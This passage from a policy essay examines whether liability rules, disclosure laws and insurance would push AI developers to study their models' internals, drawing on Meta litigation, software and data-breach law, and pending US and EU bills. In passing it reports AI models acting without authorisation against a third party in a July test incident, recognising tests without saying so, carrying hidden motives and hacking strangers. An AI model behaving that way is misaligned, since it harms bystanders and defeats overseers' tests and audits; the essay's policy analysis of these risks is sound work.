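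Meta asked a higher court in Washington to overturn Williams's order. The court refused in July 2026, holding that she had made no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026). Because that test is hard to meet, the refusal does not mean the higher court would have reached the same conclusion as Williams.

In May 2026 a federal magistrate judge in California let Meta withhold lawyers' messages urging changes to a set of slides, but ordered it to produce more versions of the slides (Daily Journal, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*, 2026). Another federal judge there ruled that Meta could not broadly use privilege to stop a former employee from testifying that its lawyers had interfered with his research, though she also questioned whether the testimony was relevant (Daily Journal, *Meta judge draws line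 between legal, business advice in privilege fight*).

On 26 August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add safety features for children to settle claims by 47 states. The settlement ended a trial that had begun the week before, before the jury reached a verdict. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) puts Meta's 2025 revenue at $201 billion, so the settlement was about a month's sales. Because it covered much more than the handling of research, it cannot show what suppressing a study would cost.

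The California rulings point to a gap in the law of evidence. A company that destroys an embarrassing study risks punishment, but one that takes legal advice and never starts the study has nothing to destroy, and the advice may stay confidential. Courts can much more easily force a company to hand over what it knows than make up for research it never did.

### What AI developers have done

There appears to be no comparable court record of an AI developer stopping a study of its models because it feared the result. Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed people about break-ins, and the Meta documents concern social media. For now, any claim that AI developers avoid knowledge in this way is an inference from their incentives.

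A developer can reasonably infer that it is better off not knowing about rare and dangerous tendencies, which customers seldom notice and it may not know how to remove. Interpretability research also produces speculative records of the kind that worry lawyers. For example, someone suing the developer could quote a false description from a natural language autoencoder and leave out the researchers' doubts about it.

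Developers do publish bad news, including OpenAI's reports of unauthorised behaviour by its models, Google DeepMind's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders and Anthropic's account of the July incident. The UK AI Security Institute ran the July exercise, so Anthropic could not have kept it secret on its own. But outsiders were unlikely to discover that an Anthropic model sometimes represented a situation as a test without saying so. Anthropic looked for this and published it, which is better evidence than its account of the July incident that the company does not simply hide whatever makes its models look worse.

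Such openness still fits Polinsky and Shavell's model, in which a firm publishes any result better than buyers would assume from its silence, even an unflattering one. A developer with a reputation for candour may lose little by admitting a moderate fault, and may still keep a much worse one to itself. Readers also cannot tell from published findings which studies a developer abandoned or never approved.

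Developers could make abandoned studies visible by registering each study with an outside body before starting it, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. They would state the question, the method and the result that would justify going further. If Meta had registered Project Mercury, outsiders could now check whether the pilot failed by the standard its researchers set beforehand.

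## Would liability for harm make firms look inside their models?

The best-known evidence that liability changes how firms run a computer system is Anderson's comparison of cash machines in America and Europe. American banks, which bore the burden of proof, had less fraud than European banks, which did not. The American banks also spent less on security, so liability seems to have led them to use the money better. The European banks stayed careless until outbreaks of fraud forced them to change.

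This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Anderson gives no fraud figures and relies on an earlier survey, and banks in four countries differ in many ways besides who bears the loss. Recorded fraud is also a poor measure, because a bank that can blame its customers will record some frauds as customers' mistakes. That would lower recorded fraud in the European countries, though, so the true gap may have been wider than the recorded one.

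The burden of proof matters most for AI. In 1980 a New York court believed a customer who denied making withdrawals that Citibank's computer records attributed to her, and it refused to treat the printout as conclusive. A bank that wanted to win such disputes then needed better evidence of what had happened at the cash machine, so the rule gave banks a reason to find out how disputed withdrawals occurred as well as to prevent unauthorized ones.

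A later change in card payments mainly rewarded fraud prevention. In October 2015, American card networks began charging the cost of counterfeit cards to whichever bank or shop had not adopted chip technology. Most American shops accepted chip cards within a few years. Banks and shops already knew that chips were hard to copy, so they did not have to discover how to prevent the fraud. AI developers have no comparable technology they can buy to prevent harm from their models.

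### How software makers avoided the bill

Software companies mostly escaped this kind of pressure through their contracts. A typical licence supplies the program "as is" and limits compensation to the price paid. The builder Mortenson used Timberline's bidding software and submitted a bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about the fault and had sent a newer version to some customers who had run into it. Washington State's Supreme Court upheld the licence in 2000, which limited what Timberline owed to the price of the software, whether or not it had looked for the fault.

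People who have no contract with the software maker face a different obstacle. American courts generally reject negligence claims for financial losses when nobody was injured and no property was damaged. Most software failures cause only financial losses. A shop that loses a week's sales because of a flaw in its supplier's software usually cannot recover the money from the company that wrote the software.

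In its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, the Biden administration proposed a law to stop software makers with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract. The law would also set higher standards of care for high-risk uses and give companies that developed their software securely a safe harbour, meaning protection from some liability. White House officials consulted legal scholars about how to define reasonable care, but the administration left office in January 2025 without sending Congress a bill.

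AI developers have adopted similar contracts. Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for AI safety laws, complains that developers "routinely use B2B contracts to disclaim responsibility" and leave the risk with smaller companies that can barely test or repair a model. But some suppliers have offered customers unlimited indemnities. Bargaining power probably explains the difference, and customers with little of it are also unlikely to have white-box access to the model.

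The Trump administration nevertheless expects to rely heavily on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing law would be more effective than new rules, according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Legal experts told Eastland that it may not be strong enough. Few precedents establish whether the developer or the business using a model should pay for the damage it does, or how careful a developer has to be.

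### Which rules reward looking?

The sponsors of one Senate bill argue that liability is better than prescribed steps because it lets companies decide how to make their products safe. That is a good argument when the company knows more than the regulator, but if neither knows much, the rule also needs to give the company a reason to learn how to make its products safe.

The earlier example of a possibly dangerous product provides a test. The product has a one-in-ten chance of causing $200 million of harm, which a $30 million safeguard would prevent. Knowing whether it is dangerous is worth $17 million to society, before subtracting the cost of the study. The value to the firm depends on the rule:

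| Rule | Value of knowing ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Strict liability, and the firm can pay in full | 17 |
| Strict liability, but the firm can pay only $80 million | 5 |
| Strict liability, but the firm can pay only $30 million | 0 |
| Negligence, judged by what the firm knew | −3 |
| Negligence, where failing to investigate is careless | 17 |
| Safe harbour for a fixed checklist, lost if the firm ignores a known danger | −3 |
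| Safe harbour only for firms that investigate and act on the result | 17 |

An advantage of strict liability is that a court does not have to ask what the firm knew or should have known. But the less a firm can pay in damages, the less it gains from looking inside its model. A firm that can pay only $80 million saves $50 million if it discovers the danger and buys the safeguard, and it has a one-in-ten chance of doing so.

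Negligence works just as well if courts treat a failure to investigate as carelessness. In 1932 a US federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners provided radios, but the court held that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device. An AI developer could likewise be careless for failing to study its model even if its competitors don't study theirs. But radios were cheap and reliable, and a court would find it much harder to fault a developer for not using an interpretability tool that sometimes produces false descriptions.

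A safe harbour encourages firms to do whatever its conditions require. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence against some data breach lawsuits if they follow a recognised cybersecurity framework. These frameworks usually include an assessment of the company's own risks, so the defence rewards some investigation. A safe harbour for AI that required only a fixed set of behavioural tests would reward firms for passing them, which a model may do because it detects that it is being tested.

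A 2025 bill in the U.S. Senate shows how such protection can discourage developers from investigating their models. Under certain conditions, it would give them immunity for errors that arise when professionals such as doctors use their AI. It would still allow state-law claims for fraud or "knowing misrepresentation". But a developer that has never investigated a fault can hardly misrepresent it knowingly, so the conditions for immunity would need to include an investigation.

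### When nobody can explain the output

Even under strict liability, an injured person usually has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. Suppose 100 people each sue a developer for $1 million, and its model caused half the injuries. Nobody can tell which half without a detailed study that both sides would see.

The developer pays $50 million if it does the study, whoever has the burden of proof. Without the study, it pays nothing if the claimants have to prove their cases and $100 million if it has to disprove them. Shifting the burden to the developer therefore turns the study from a $50 million loss into a $50 million gain, before the cost of doing it. American banks were in a similar position when customers disputed withdrawals.

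The study may not produce an answer, and the developer would then pay $50 million for injuries it did not cause, however hard it had looked. In Anthropic's recent game, auditors found a well-concealed motive in only 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, so this could happen often. A full reversal of the burden of proof would act partly as a tax on selling models that nobody can explain. That might be reasonable for the most dangerous uses, but it would reward research only to the extent that it worked.

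Legislators have proposed less drastic changes. The AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025), which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let a court infer a defect from circumstantial evidence. The incident would have to be of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, and not result solely from something else. The injured person would not have to identify the specific defect, so a developer could no longer rely on the model's opacity to defeat the claim.

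Other parts of the bill are less favourable to research. Someone who claims that a model's design was defective would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk. If the developer had tested a safer training method and rejected it, its own records might supply the proof. Someone who claims that the developer failed to warn of a risk would have to show that it knew of the risk or should have foreseen it given existing scientific knowledge. Because the developer could be liable for risks it should have foreseen, it would gain less by not looking, but it could still argue that nobody knew enough to foresee an unusual fault.

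The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further in helping claimants prove their case. It is due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software, including AI. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and will presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes a defect or its link to the harm excessively difficult to prove, the court must also presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can rebut the presumption, which gives it a reason to be able to explain its model.

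The directive keeps an exception for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states can limit it. A developer can't use the exception just because it didn't know about a defect. But every published advance in interpretability makes the exception harder to use, which gives developers a small reason to keep their methods private. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, for injury, damaged property and lost data. A company that loses money because of a faulty model has to rely on its contract or on national law.

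A separate AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have made some negligence claims easier to prove by letting courts presume a link between a developer's breach of duty and what the AI did. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after incidents involving AI agents, and a debate that now includes harm done during testing, before a product is on sale.

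Liability for harm during testing needs particular care, because developers will have a reason to test less realistically if they face heavy damages for accidents in tests but can easily avoid paying for accidents after release. The July incident showed that realistic tests can endanger strangers, who deserve compensation if they are hurt, but it also revealed a serious fault in Mythos 5.

### Firms that cannot pay

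A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages for a harm, and the threat of damages then does not fully deter it. Suppose the $1 billion of expected harm in the earlier example comes from a 1 per cent chance of a $100 billion disaster. A developer with $40 billion would lose everything in the disaster but could pay only 40 per cent of the damages. Its expected bill is therefore $400 million. Applying the same formula as before:

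z* = (√(0.1 × 400) − 1) / 0.1 ≈ 53.2

The developer spends about $53 million on understanding its model, compared with the $21.6 million it would spend if it bore only $100 million of the expected harm. The best total is still $90 million. Spending plus all losses falls from $337.8 million to $211.4 million, and would be $190 million at the best level. Liability can achieve most of the possible gain, about 86 per cent in this example, even if the developer could never pay for the worst case.

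Liability is a weaker incentive for smaller developers, even if their models could do as much harm as a large company's. A developer with $1 billion would expect to pay only $10 million, and would spend nothing. A large company might also put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets.

Limited assets also affect which research is worthwhile for a developer. In the example, understanding the model makes the disaster less likely. Suppose instead that it halved the damage, from $100 billion to $50 billion. The developer would still lose all of its $40 billion, so it would gain nothing from the research. Liability would therefore give it a reason to study what might start a disaster, but not how to contain one.

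Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would partly deal with insolvent developers by allowing claims against the business that used the model. That business could then seek repayment from the developer, but an insolvent developer would have little to repay it with. Businesses would therefore have a reason to avoid developers with few assets. They would also want evidence that the model was safe, but most would be unable to check that evidence.

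Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued in a 2024 paper that harm from especially dangerous AI should carry strict liability, which American law already applies to activities such as blasting. He also wanted courts to award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a smaller accident could easily have become a catastrophe too large to pay for. Courts normally reserve such awards for malicious or reckless behaviour, but Weil would not require either.

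Suppose the fault that might cause the $100 billion disaster is also expected to cause $60 million of harm in smaller accidents. The $40 billion developer now expects to pay $460 million and spends about $58 million on understanding its model. It still doesn't expect to pay for $600 million of the disaster's expected harm. If courts award punitive damages of ten times the harm in the smaller cases, they add that $600 million to what the developer expects to pay. It then spends about $93 million on understanding its model, which is the best amount for society when the smaller accidents are included.

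This works only if smaller accidents usually come first and have the same cause as the disaster. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. In 2003 the US Supreme Court held that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, so even the multiplier in this example might be unconstitutional.

Weil's proposal could also discourage research. The best evidence that an accident might have been much worse would often come from the developer's own studies, so a developer with alarming results could have to pay more in damages than one that had never studied its models. Courts could prevent this by assuming the worst about a developer that had done no research, but they would be guessing how much worse the accident might have been.

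Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, has criticised lawsuits as an unpredictable way to govern AI. In 2025 he proposed letting developers opt into certification by private bodies under government supervision, in exchange for protection from some lawsuits. Certification would give developers more certainty about what to do, but it depends on the certifier asking the right questions. Under strict liability, a developer pays even for harm from dangers that a certifier would have missed.

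The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would write strict liability for advanced AI into state law. It treats such AI as an "ultra-hazardous activity" because reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. According to the institute's summary, the bill would also void contracts that require other companies to cover a developer's liability. This would stop developers from avoiding liability by contract, as software makers did, but it would not give them more money to pay damages.

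### When full liability misdirects spending

Making a firm pay for all the damage is not always best, even if it can afford to. Lam (2015), in *Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity*, analyses a software company that can spend money on preventing attacks and on finding faults before hackers do. When it finds a fault, it can warn its customers, and some of them then protect themselves, for example by installing an update. Full liability makes the company pay for the damage customers suffer, but not for the time and money they spend protecting themselves.

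Suppose an attack exploiting a fault in a model has a 50 per cent chance of happening. It would do $100 million of damage to customers without a warning and $40 million with one, but warned customers would also spend $20 million on precautions, whether or not the attack happened. Finding the fault and warning customers would reduce expected damage by $30 million, so a company liable for all the damage would pay up to $30 million to find it. Society would gain only $10 million, because customers would spend $20 million on precautions.

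The company therefore spends too much on finding faults. Because it expects to find them, it also spends too little on preventing attacks. Lam proves that a legal minimum for prevention, combined with partial liability, can correct both errors. In the example, making the company pay a third of the damage would reduce its gain from finding the fault to $10 million, the same as society's. With no liability, the company would spend too little on finding faults.

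Full liability would be enough if damages also compensated customers for their precautions. Courts rarely award this, partly because it is hard to estimate how much time and effort people spend protecting themselves. Lam first assumes the firm pays the damages to the regulator as a fine, then shows that partial liability still works if the money goes to customers instead.

The argument for partial liability is weaker for AI. If a model attacks a stranger's computer, the victim may have had no warning and no chance to take precautions. Full liability would then not distort the developer's spending in this way, because there would be no precaution costs to leave out. Even people who receive a warning often do little. Lam notes that after a data breach at the American company ChoicePoint, fewer than 10 per cent of victims took up the company's free credit monitoring and insurance.

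The case for a minimum standard is stronger. In Lam's model, a company that can repair faults later is more likely to release a less secure product now. AI developers have the same temptation, but may be unable to repair the faults they find. Requiring some investigation before release would reduce the danger of relying on later repairs, and liability would still give developers a reason to do more than the minimum.

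### American cases and bills

The best-known American lawsuits over AI concern chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a mother sued after her teenage son's suicide. The court allowed her product liability claim to proceed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective. In August 2025, another family sued OpenAI over a teenager's suicide.

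These cases may push firms to improve their chatbots more than to explain them. The conversations are on record, so a jury does not need to know which activations produced each sentence to judge whether the company should have stopped them. Age checks and filters could reduce the risk without interpretability research. Explaining the model would matter more if the company argued that it could not have foreseen a rare fault.

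Existing law is harder to apply to AI agents that attack strangers. The main American hacking law requires proof of intent (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Weil told Bloomberg that current law might hold nobody responsible if an agent did something for which a person could be prosecuted.

A California law known as AB 316 bars companies from arguing in their defense that their AI acted autonomously. According to the website Humanoid Liability, a company can still argue that the AI did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that the company took ordinary care. Plaintiffs therefore still face most of the problems of proof.

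Several proposals in Congress would go further, but none was law in early December 2026:

| Proposal | When the developer would pay | Likely effect on looking |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | For defects, even if it took all possible care; also for careless design or warnings | Strong for defects; weaker for warnings |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | For hacking, if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known the agent could hack | Depends on how courts read "should have known" |
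| CLAIM Act | For harm, even if it took reasonable care | Strong if the developer can pay |
| SAFE AI Act | For a model's unintended actions against third parties | Strong if reasonable care is no defence |

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would make developers criminally as well as civilly liable. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports Murphy's view that executives might go to prison. The threat of prison could deter managers whose company cannot pay damages. But managers who fear prosecution may also prefer not to receive a report showing that their company's model can hack.

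Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). This matters because people who are not party to a contract have the least protection under existing law. Financial losses need attention too, and a later Senate proposal explicitly includes them along with injury and property damage, according to a summary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

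The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the four. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November that proposes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the discussion draft also includes liability for unintended actions against third parties. The maintainer in the July incident was such a third party, although no real-world harm followed.

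Under a liability rule for unintended actions, a developer could not escape liability by showing that it never meant or expected the model to act as it did, so it would benefit much less from not understanding its models. The draft combines this rule with government testing and safety standards, much as Lam recommends combining liability with a minimum standard. However, the draft has only one Republican backer. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, and models released before then could already have caused the accidents it is meant to prevent.

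### What insurers made their clients do

Insurers could turn the distant threat of a lawsuit into a yearly premium for developers. Cyber insurance is evidence of how well this can work for software.

Cyber insurers were able to change how companies behaved, but they did so only after heavy losses. For years, most asked clients to complete a questionnaire and required few changes. They became stricter in 2020 and 2021 because of claims for ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Prices rose sharply, and many insurers began to insist on backups, tools for detecting intruders, and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password.

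Insurers still relied heavily on what clients told them. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had said it protected its systems with multi-factor authentication when it did so only for its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. A proper inspection beforehand might have prevented both the security gap and the dispute.

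Insurers were also better at spreading known precautions than at finding new ones. They knew that requiring a second proof of identity would stop many attacks. They learned less from individual break-ins, partly because lawyers often discouraged written reports. An AI insurer would have a harder task because there is no standard interpretability check for it to require.

Insurance contracts can also discourage firms from investigating their models. Many liability policies exclude claims arising from problems that the client already knew about and did not disclose. A developer that finds a fault in its model may therefore have to report it and pay more for cover, while one that does not investigate has nothing to report. An insurer could offset this by charging developers more if they have not investigated, provided competitors did not offer them the same cover for less.

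Some insurers are trying to avoid covering AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An exclusion gives a wealthy developer more reason to study its models, because it bears more of the risk itself. If the developer has few assets, an exclusion may just leave victims unpaid.

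Other insurers have started selling policies specifically for AI. Armilla, working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, launched one in 2025 that can pay when an AI product performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched the same year, combines insurance with a safety standard and independent tests. Such policies reward developers for measuring performance and should work best for common errors. An assessor can measure how often a chatbot gives wrong answers without knowing why it gives them, but a low error rate is weak evidence that the chatbot has no rare and very expensive faults.

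The American nuclear industry has one way to insure against such losses. Reactor owners must carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every owner contributes up to roughly $160 million per reactor, and the law caps the owners' total liability. Each owner therefore has a financial reason to care whether the others run their plants safely, and the insurers send engineers to inspect the plants.

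A similar pool of AI developers could pay for a larger disaster than any one of them could. It would also give careful developers a reason to demand that careless ones study their models. But reactor owners rarely compete for the same customers, and their inspectors work with well-understood physics. AI developers would have to reveal their most valuable secrets to inspectors who answer to their rivals.

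## Do disclosure laws change what firms do or only what they report?

Disclosure laws require less of a firm than liability does. The firm must tell people about a failure or a risk, and customers, investors or officials are expected to respond. California passed the first American law requiring disclosure of data breaches in 2002, and by 2018 every other state had followed. A company that loses personal information, such as Social Security numbers, must tell the people affected. Legislators hoped that those people would protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit. They also hoped to change what companies do, by giving them a reason to improve their security so that they wouldn't have to send the notices.

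### Comparing the states

The laws took effect at different times, so researchers can compare states that had one with states that did not. Suppose reported identity thefts rise from 80 to 84 per 100,000 people in a state that adopts a law, and from 70 to 77 in a state without one. If the first state had also seen a 10 per cent rise, it would have had 88 thefts, so the law seems to have prevented four, or about 4.5 per cent. Researchers make this comparison for all states and periods at once by estimating:

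log(thefts) = β × law + state effect + period effect + other factors + error

Here law is 1 if the state has a law in force and 0 otherwise, and β is roughly the proportional change in thefts that the law causes. The state effect removes lasting differences between states, and the period effect removes changes that affect the whole country. The method assumes that thefts would have followed similar trends in every state without the laws.

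*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) applied this method to reports that victims made to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. The published version estimates that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1 per cent. A draft put the figure at 5.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of 1.7 to 9.8. The effect seemed brief. One year after adoption the reduction was about 3 per cent, and six months later there was no clear effect. Stricter laws did not reduce identity theft more than weak ones did.

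They attribute the fall to fewer thefts caused by data breaches, but their figures count thefts from every cause, including stolen wallets. One survey they cite found that businesses controlled the stolen information in 35 per cent of cases. If breaches caused that share of thefts, those thefts would have had to fall by about 17 per cent to reduce the total by 6.1 per cent. That seems a lot to attribute to letters, since 44 per cent of identity theft victims in another survey ignored them. Companies may have improved their security, or the estimate may be too high. The study has no measure of security that could settle the matter.

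*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) covers about 20 years and estimates the effects of the laws' provisions separately. It compares each state with a weighted mix of other states chosen to match its earlier trend. A basic duty to notify customers reduced identity theft reports by only 3 to 5 per cent. Laws that also required companies to notify a state regulator reduced them by about 10 per cent, as did laws that covered the loss of encrypted data. Where companies had to send letters even about breaches they considered low-risk, reports rose by about 5 per cent. This may be because people who receive too many warnings stop reading them, or because the letters prompt some people to report thefts that would otherwise have gone unrecorded.

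### Looking inside the companies

Comparing states could miss much of the laws' effect on what firms do. The laws protect a state's residents wherever the company is based, so a national retailer had to notify Californians of data breaches from 2003 and may have improved its security for all its customers.

Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, avoided this problem by checking what software companies' websites ran on. The computer that hosts a website usually sends visitors the name and version of its software, and the Internet Archive had saved these details for 213,810 American companies. The main test of California's law used only about 14,000 of them, which were restaurants, shops, nursing homes and other local businesses that ran Apache, a free web server that did not update itself. A florist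 in Ohio has few customers in California, so it makes a good comparison for a florist in San Diego.

After the law, Californian firms ran software about ten days newer than they otherwise would have. This was a 1.7 per cent improvement on the average age of 19 months, or up to 2.7 per cent under different assumptions about firms that hid their version number. For firms with more than 250 employees, the software was about six weeks newer. Users of Microsoft's server showed no clear change, although the data included only their major upgrades.

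These changes in behaviour are real but small. Older software is associated with a higher risk of a reported hack, and Murciano-Goroff's estimate of that relationship implies that software 1.7 per cent newer would lower the odds by only about 0.3 per cent. Firms also need no new knowledge to install an update, because Apache's developers have already found the flaw and written the fix.

Hospitals responded in a similar way. Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker found in 2011 that hospitals encrypted more of their data where the law exempted them from reporting the loss of encrypted records. Hospitals did what the exemption rewarded, but Kesari's results suggest that states without it protected patients better.

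Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, report the most favourable evidence on breaches. They compared individual companies before and after the laws and found that breaches fell significantly, especially at firms that relied on sensitive customer data. Firms subject to the laws were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to correct weaknesses in their internal IT controls. This bears on model understanding because a company has to find a weakness before it can correct it.

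Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, reach the opposite conclusion. They studied the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 2005 to 2019 and found no significant change in the number of breaches or records lost, even where customers could sue. Like Romanosky and colleagues, they found an early fall in identity theft, but it disappeared when they included the later years.

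### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from relying on breach counts. A notification law brings breaches to light, so the count can rise while security improves. Fourteen states began publishing lists of breaches during the years Vaaler and Greenwood studied, which made breaches easier to count. Their data also begin two years after California's law took effect and may assign all the records lost in a national breach to the company's home state. They took several steps to reduce these problems, such as checking healthcare breaches separately because those reports came mostly from federal sources.

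Kim and colleagues found a fall in reported breaches even though the laws should have made more breaches visible, so their result is harder to dismiss. However, a company that stops looking for intruders will also have fewer breaches to report. The new executives and corrected weaknesses suggest the improvement was at least partly real.

The studies also differ greatly in how small an effect they could detect. The ranges below follow from each study's standard errors:

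| Study | What changed | Estimate | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanosky and colleagues (draft) | Identity theft reports | −5.7% | −9.8% to −1.7% |
| Murciano-Goroff | Age of server software | −1.7% | −3.0% to −0.4% |
| Vaaler and Greenwood | Number of breaches | −4% | −24% to +21% |
| Vaaler and Greenwood | Records lost | +16% | −71% to +356% |

Vaaler and Greenwood call their results "precisely estimated nulls", but their data could not rule out a fall of almost a quarter in the number of breaches. They count an effect on lost records as meaningful only if it exceeds 36 per cent of a standard deviation, which here means a fall of more than 80 per cent. Their results are compatible with the modest benefits the other studies found. The laws probably made firms somewhat more careful, but the evidence is against a dramatic effect.

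### Customers who come back anyway

Disclosure is supposed to work mainly by making companies afraid of losing customers. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tested this using a data breach at Home Depot, the American home improvement chain. In September 2014 a journalist revealed that hackers had been stealing its customers' card details for months. Home Depot later put the number of stolen cards at 56 million.

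The breach affected every store, so Hydari and colleagues needed another comparison group. They reasoned that angry customers could leave most easily if they lived near a Lowe's, the chain's main rival. Using 20 weeks of debit card sales data from a large bank, they compared 188 stores that had a Lowe's within three miles with 114 that did not.

Sales at the two groups of stores did not diverge after the news. The sales figures are noisy, so a fall of about 16 per cent could have gone undetected, but the number of visits is more reliable and is consistent with a fall of at most about 5 per cent. The comparison would miss a fall that affected both groups equally, for instance if customers put off repairs. But some customers probably switched from debit cards to cash after the theft, which would have looked like lost sales, yet no loss appeared.

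An earlier study did find a drop in spending at another retailer, but the customers whose data had been exposed moved to a different sales channel of the same company, and the effect faded. The owner of the clothing chain T.J. Maxx reported costs of $178 million from a breach disclosed in 2007, and a year later its quarterly profit was up 47 per cent.

A company can also spend money on softening the reaction instead of preventing the next breach. Romanosky, Sharp and Acquisti (2014), in *Public disclosure of data breaches*, model a firm that chooses how much to spend on prevention, x₁, and on its response after a breach, x₂. Its expected cost is:

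c(x₁) + p(x₁) × [i + d(x₂) + r(x₂) + αH]

Prevention costs the firm c and lowers p, the probability of a breach. After a breach, the firm pays i to investigate, d to respond, and a share α of its customers' losses, H. It also loses r from damage to its reputation.

Suppose a $1.2 million precaution would halve a 10 per cent chance of a breach. If a breach kept secret would cost the firm $10 million, the precaution saves $0.5 million on average, so the firm doesn't buy it. A disclosure law that adds $20 million in lost reputation raises the saving to $1.5 million, so the firm buys it. But if spending $3 million on advertising and free credit monitoring after a breach would reduce the reputational loss to $5 million, a breach costs $18 million in total. The precaution then saves $0.9 million, and the firm again doesn't buy it. The law has changed how the firm responds to breaches, which may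 help customers through credit monitoring, but breaches are as frequent as they were before the law.

### When someone else keeps the score

Publicity seems to work better when readers can compare companies. Spam is a good test because companies that send it often do not know that criminals have taken over their computers, and the nuisance falls on strangers. In a randomised experiment with 7,919 American organisations, He, Lee and colleagues (*How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations' Outbound Spam Volume?*, 2016) measured how much spam each one sent, compared it with others in the same industry, and shared the results either privately or publicly. Sharing the results publicly significantly reduced spam from the organisations that had originally sent the most.

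Tang, Linden and colleagues published rankings of networks in eight countries and estimated, in *Reputation as Public Policy for Internet Security*, that this reduced outgoing spam by about 16 per cent. Murciano-Goroff found a much smaller change in server software, although the two measures are hard to compare.

Researchers could see the spam from outside, so the organisations did not have to investigate anything to be ranked, and none could improve its position by staying ignorant. Outsiders cannot see most of what matters about a language model's internals without the developer's cooperation, so a ranking of AI developers would depend much more on what the developers choose to measure.

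### One flaw and one deadline

Security researchers put a different kind of pressure on software companies by publishing individual flaws. They usually tell the company privately first and give it time to write a fix. Since 2000, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has normally published flaws after 45 days, whether or not a fix is ready. The company therefore knows what it has to fix and when the public will find out.

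Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang reported in 2010 that companies patched software flaws faster when the flaws were made public. At any given moment, a company that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so once the flaw was public. In an earlier theoretical paper, Arora, Telang and Hao Xu showed why it matters how long a company is given before publication. Immediate publication helps attackers before users can protect themselves, but a company that faces no threat of publication takes too long to release a patch.

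In Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a software blogger reanalysed the raw data and found that publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched for longer than privately reported ones, probably because researchers reported the most dangerous flaws privately and companies fixed those first. After adjusting for severity, the blogger concluded that patches for privately reported flaws took about 35 per cent longer. But the model showed a positive average effect for private disclosure, which in this type of model would normally mean faster patches. Unless the blogger swapped the two groups' labels, the reanalysis does not support its own conclusion, so it neither confirms nor overturns the 2010 result.

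Deadlines would help with some AI faults. A developer that learns of a new way to get around its safeguards can often block it within weeks. A deadline helps less when nobody knows what causes the behaviour, as in the July incident, because the developer might only train the model until the published example no longer works. To reward understanding, the publisher would have to ask for an explanation of the cause as well as a fix.

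### What investors learn

American securities law relies on investors to act on what companies disclose. A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in July 2023 requires a listed company to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The report covers the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business. The company can leave out technical details that would hinder its response.

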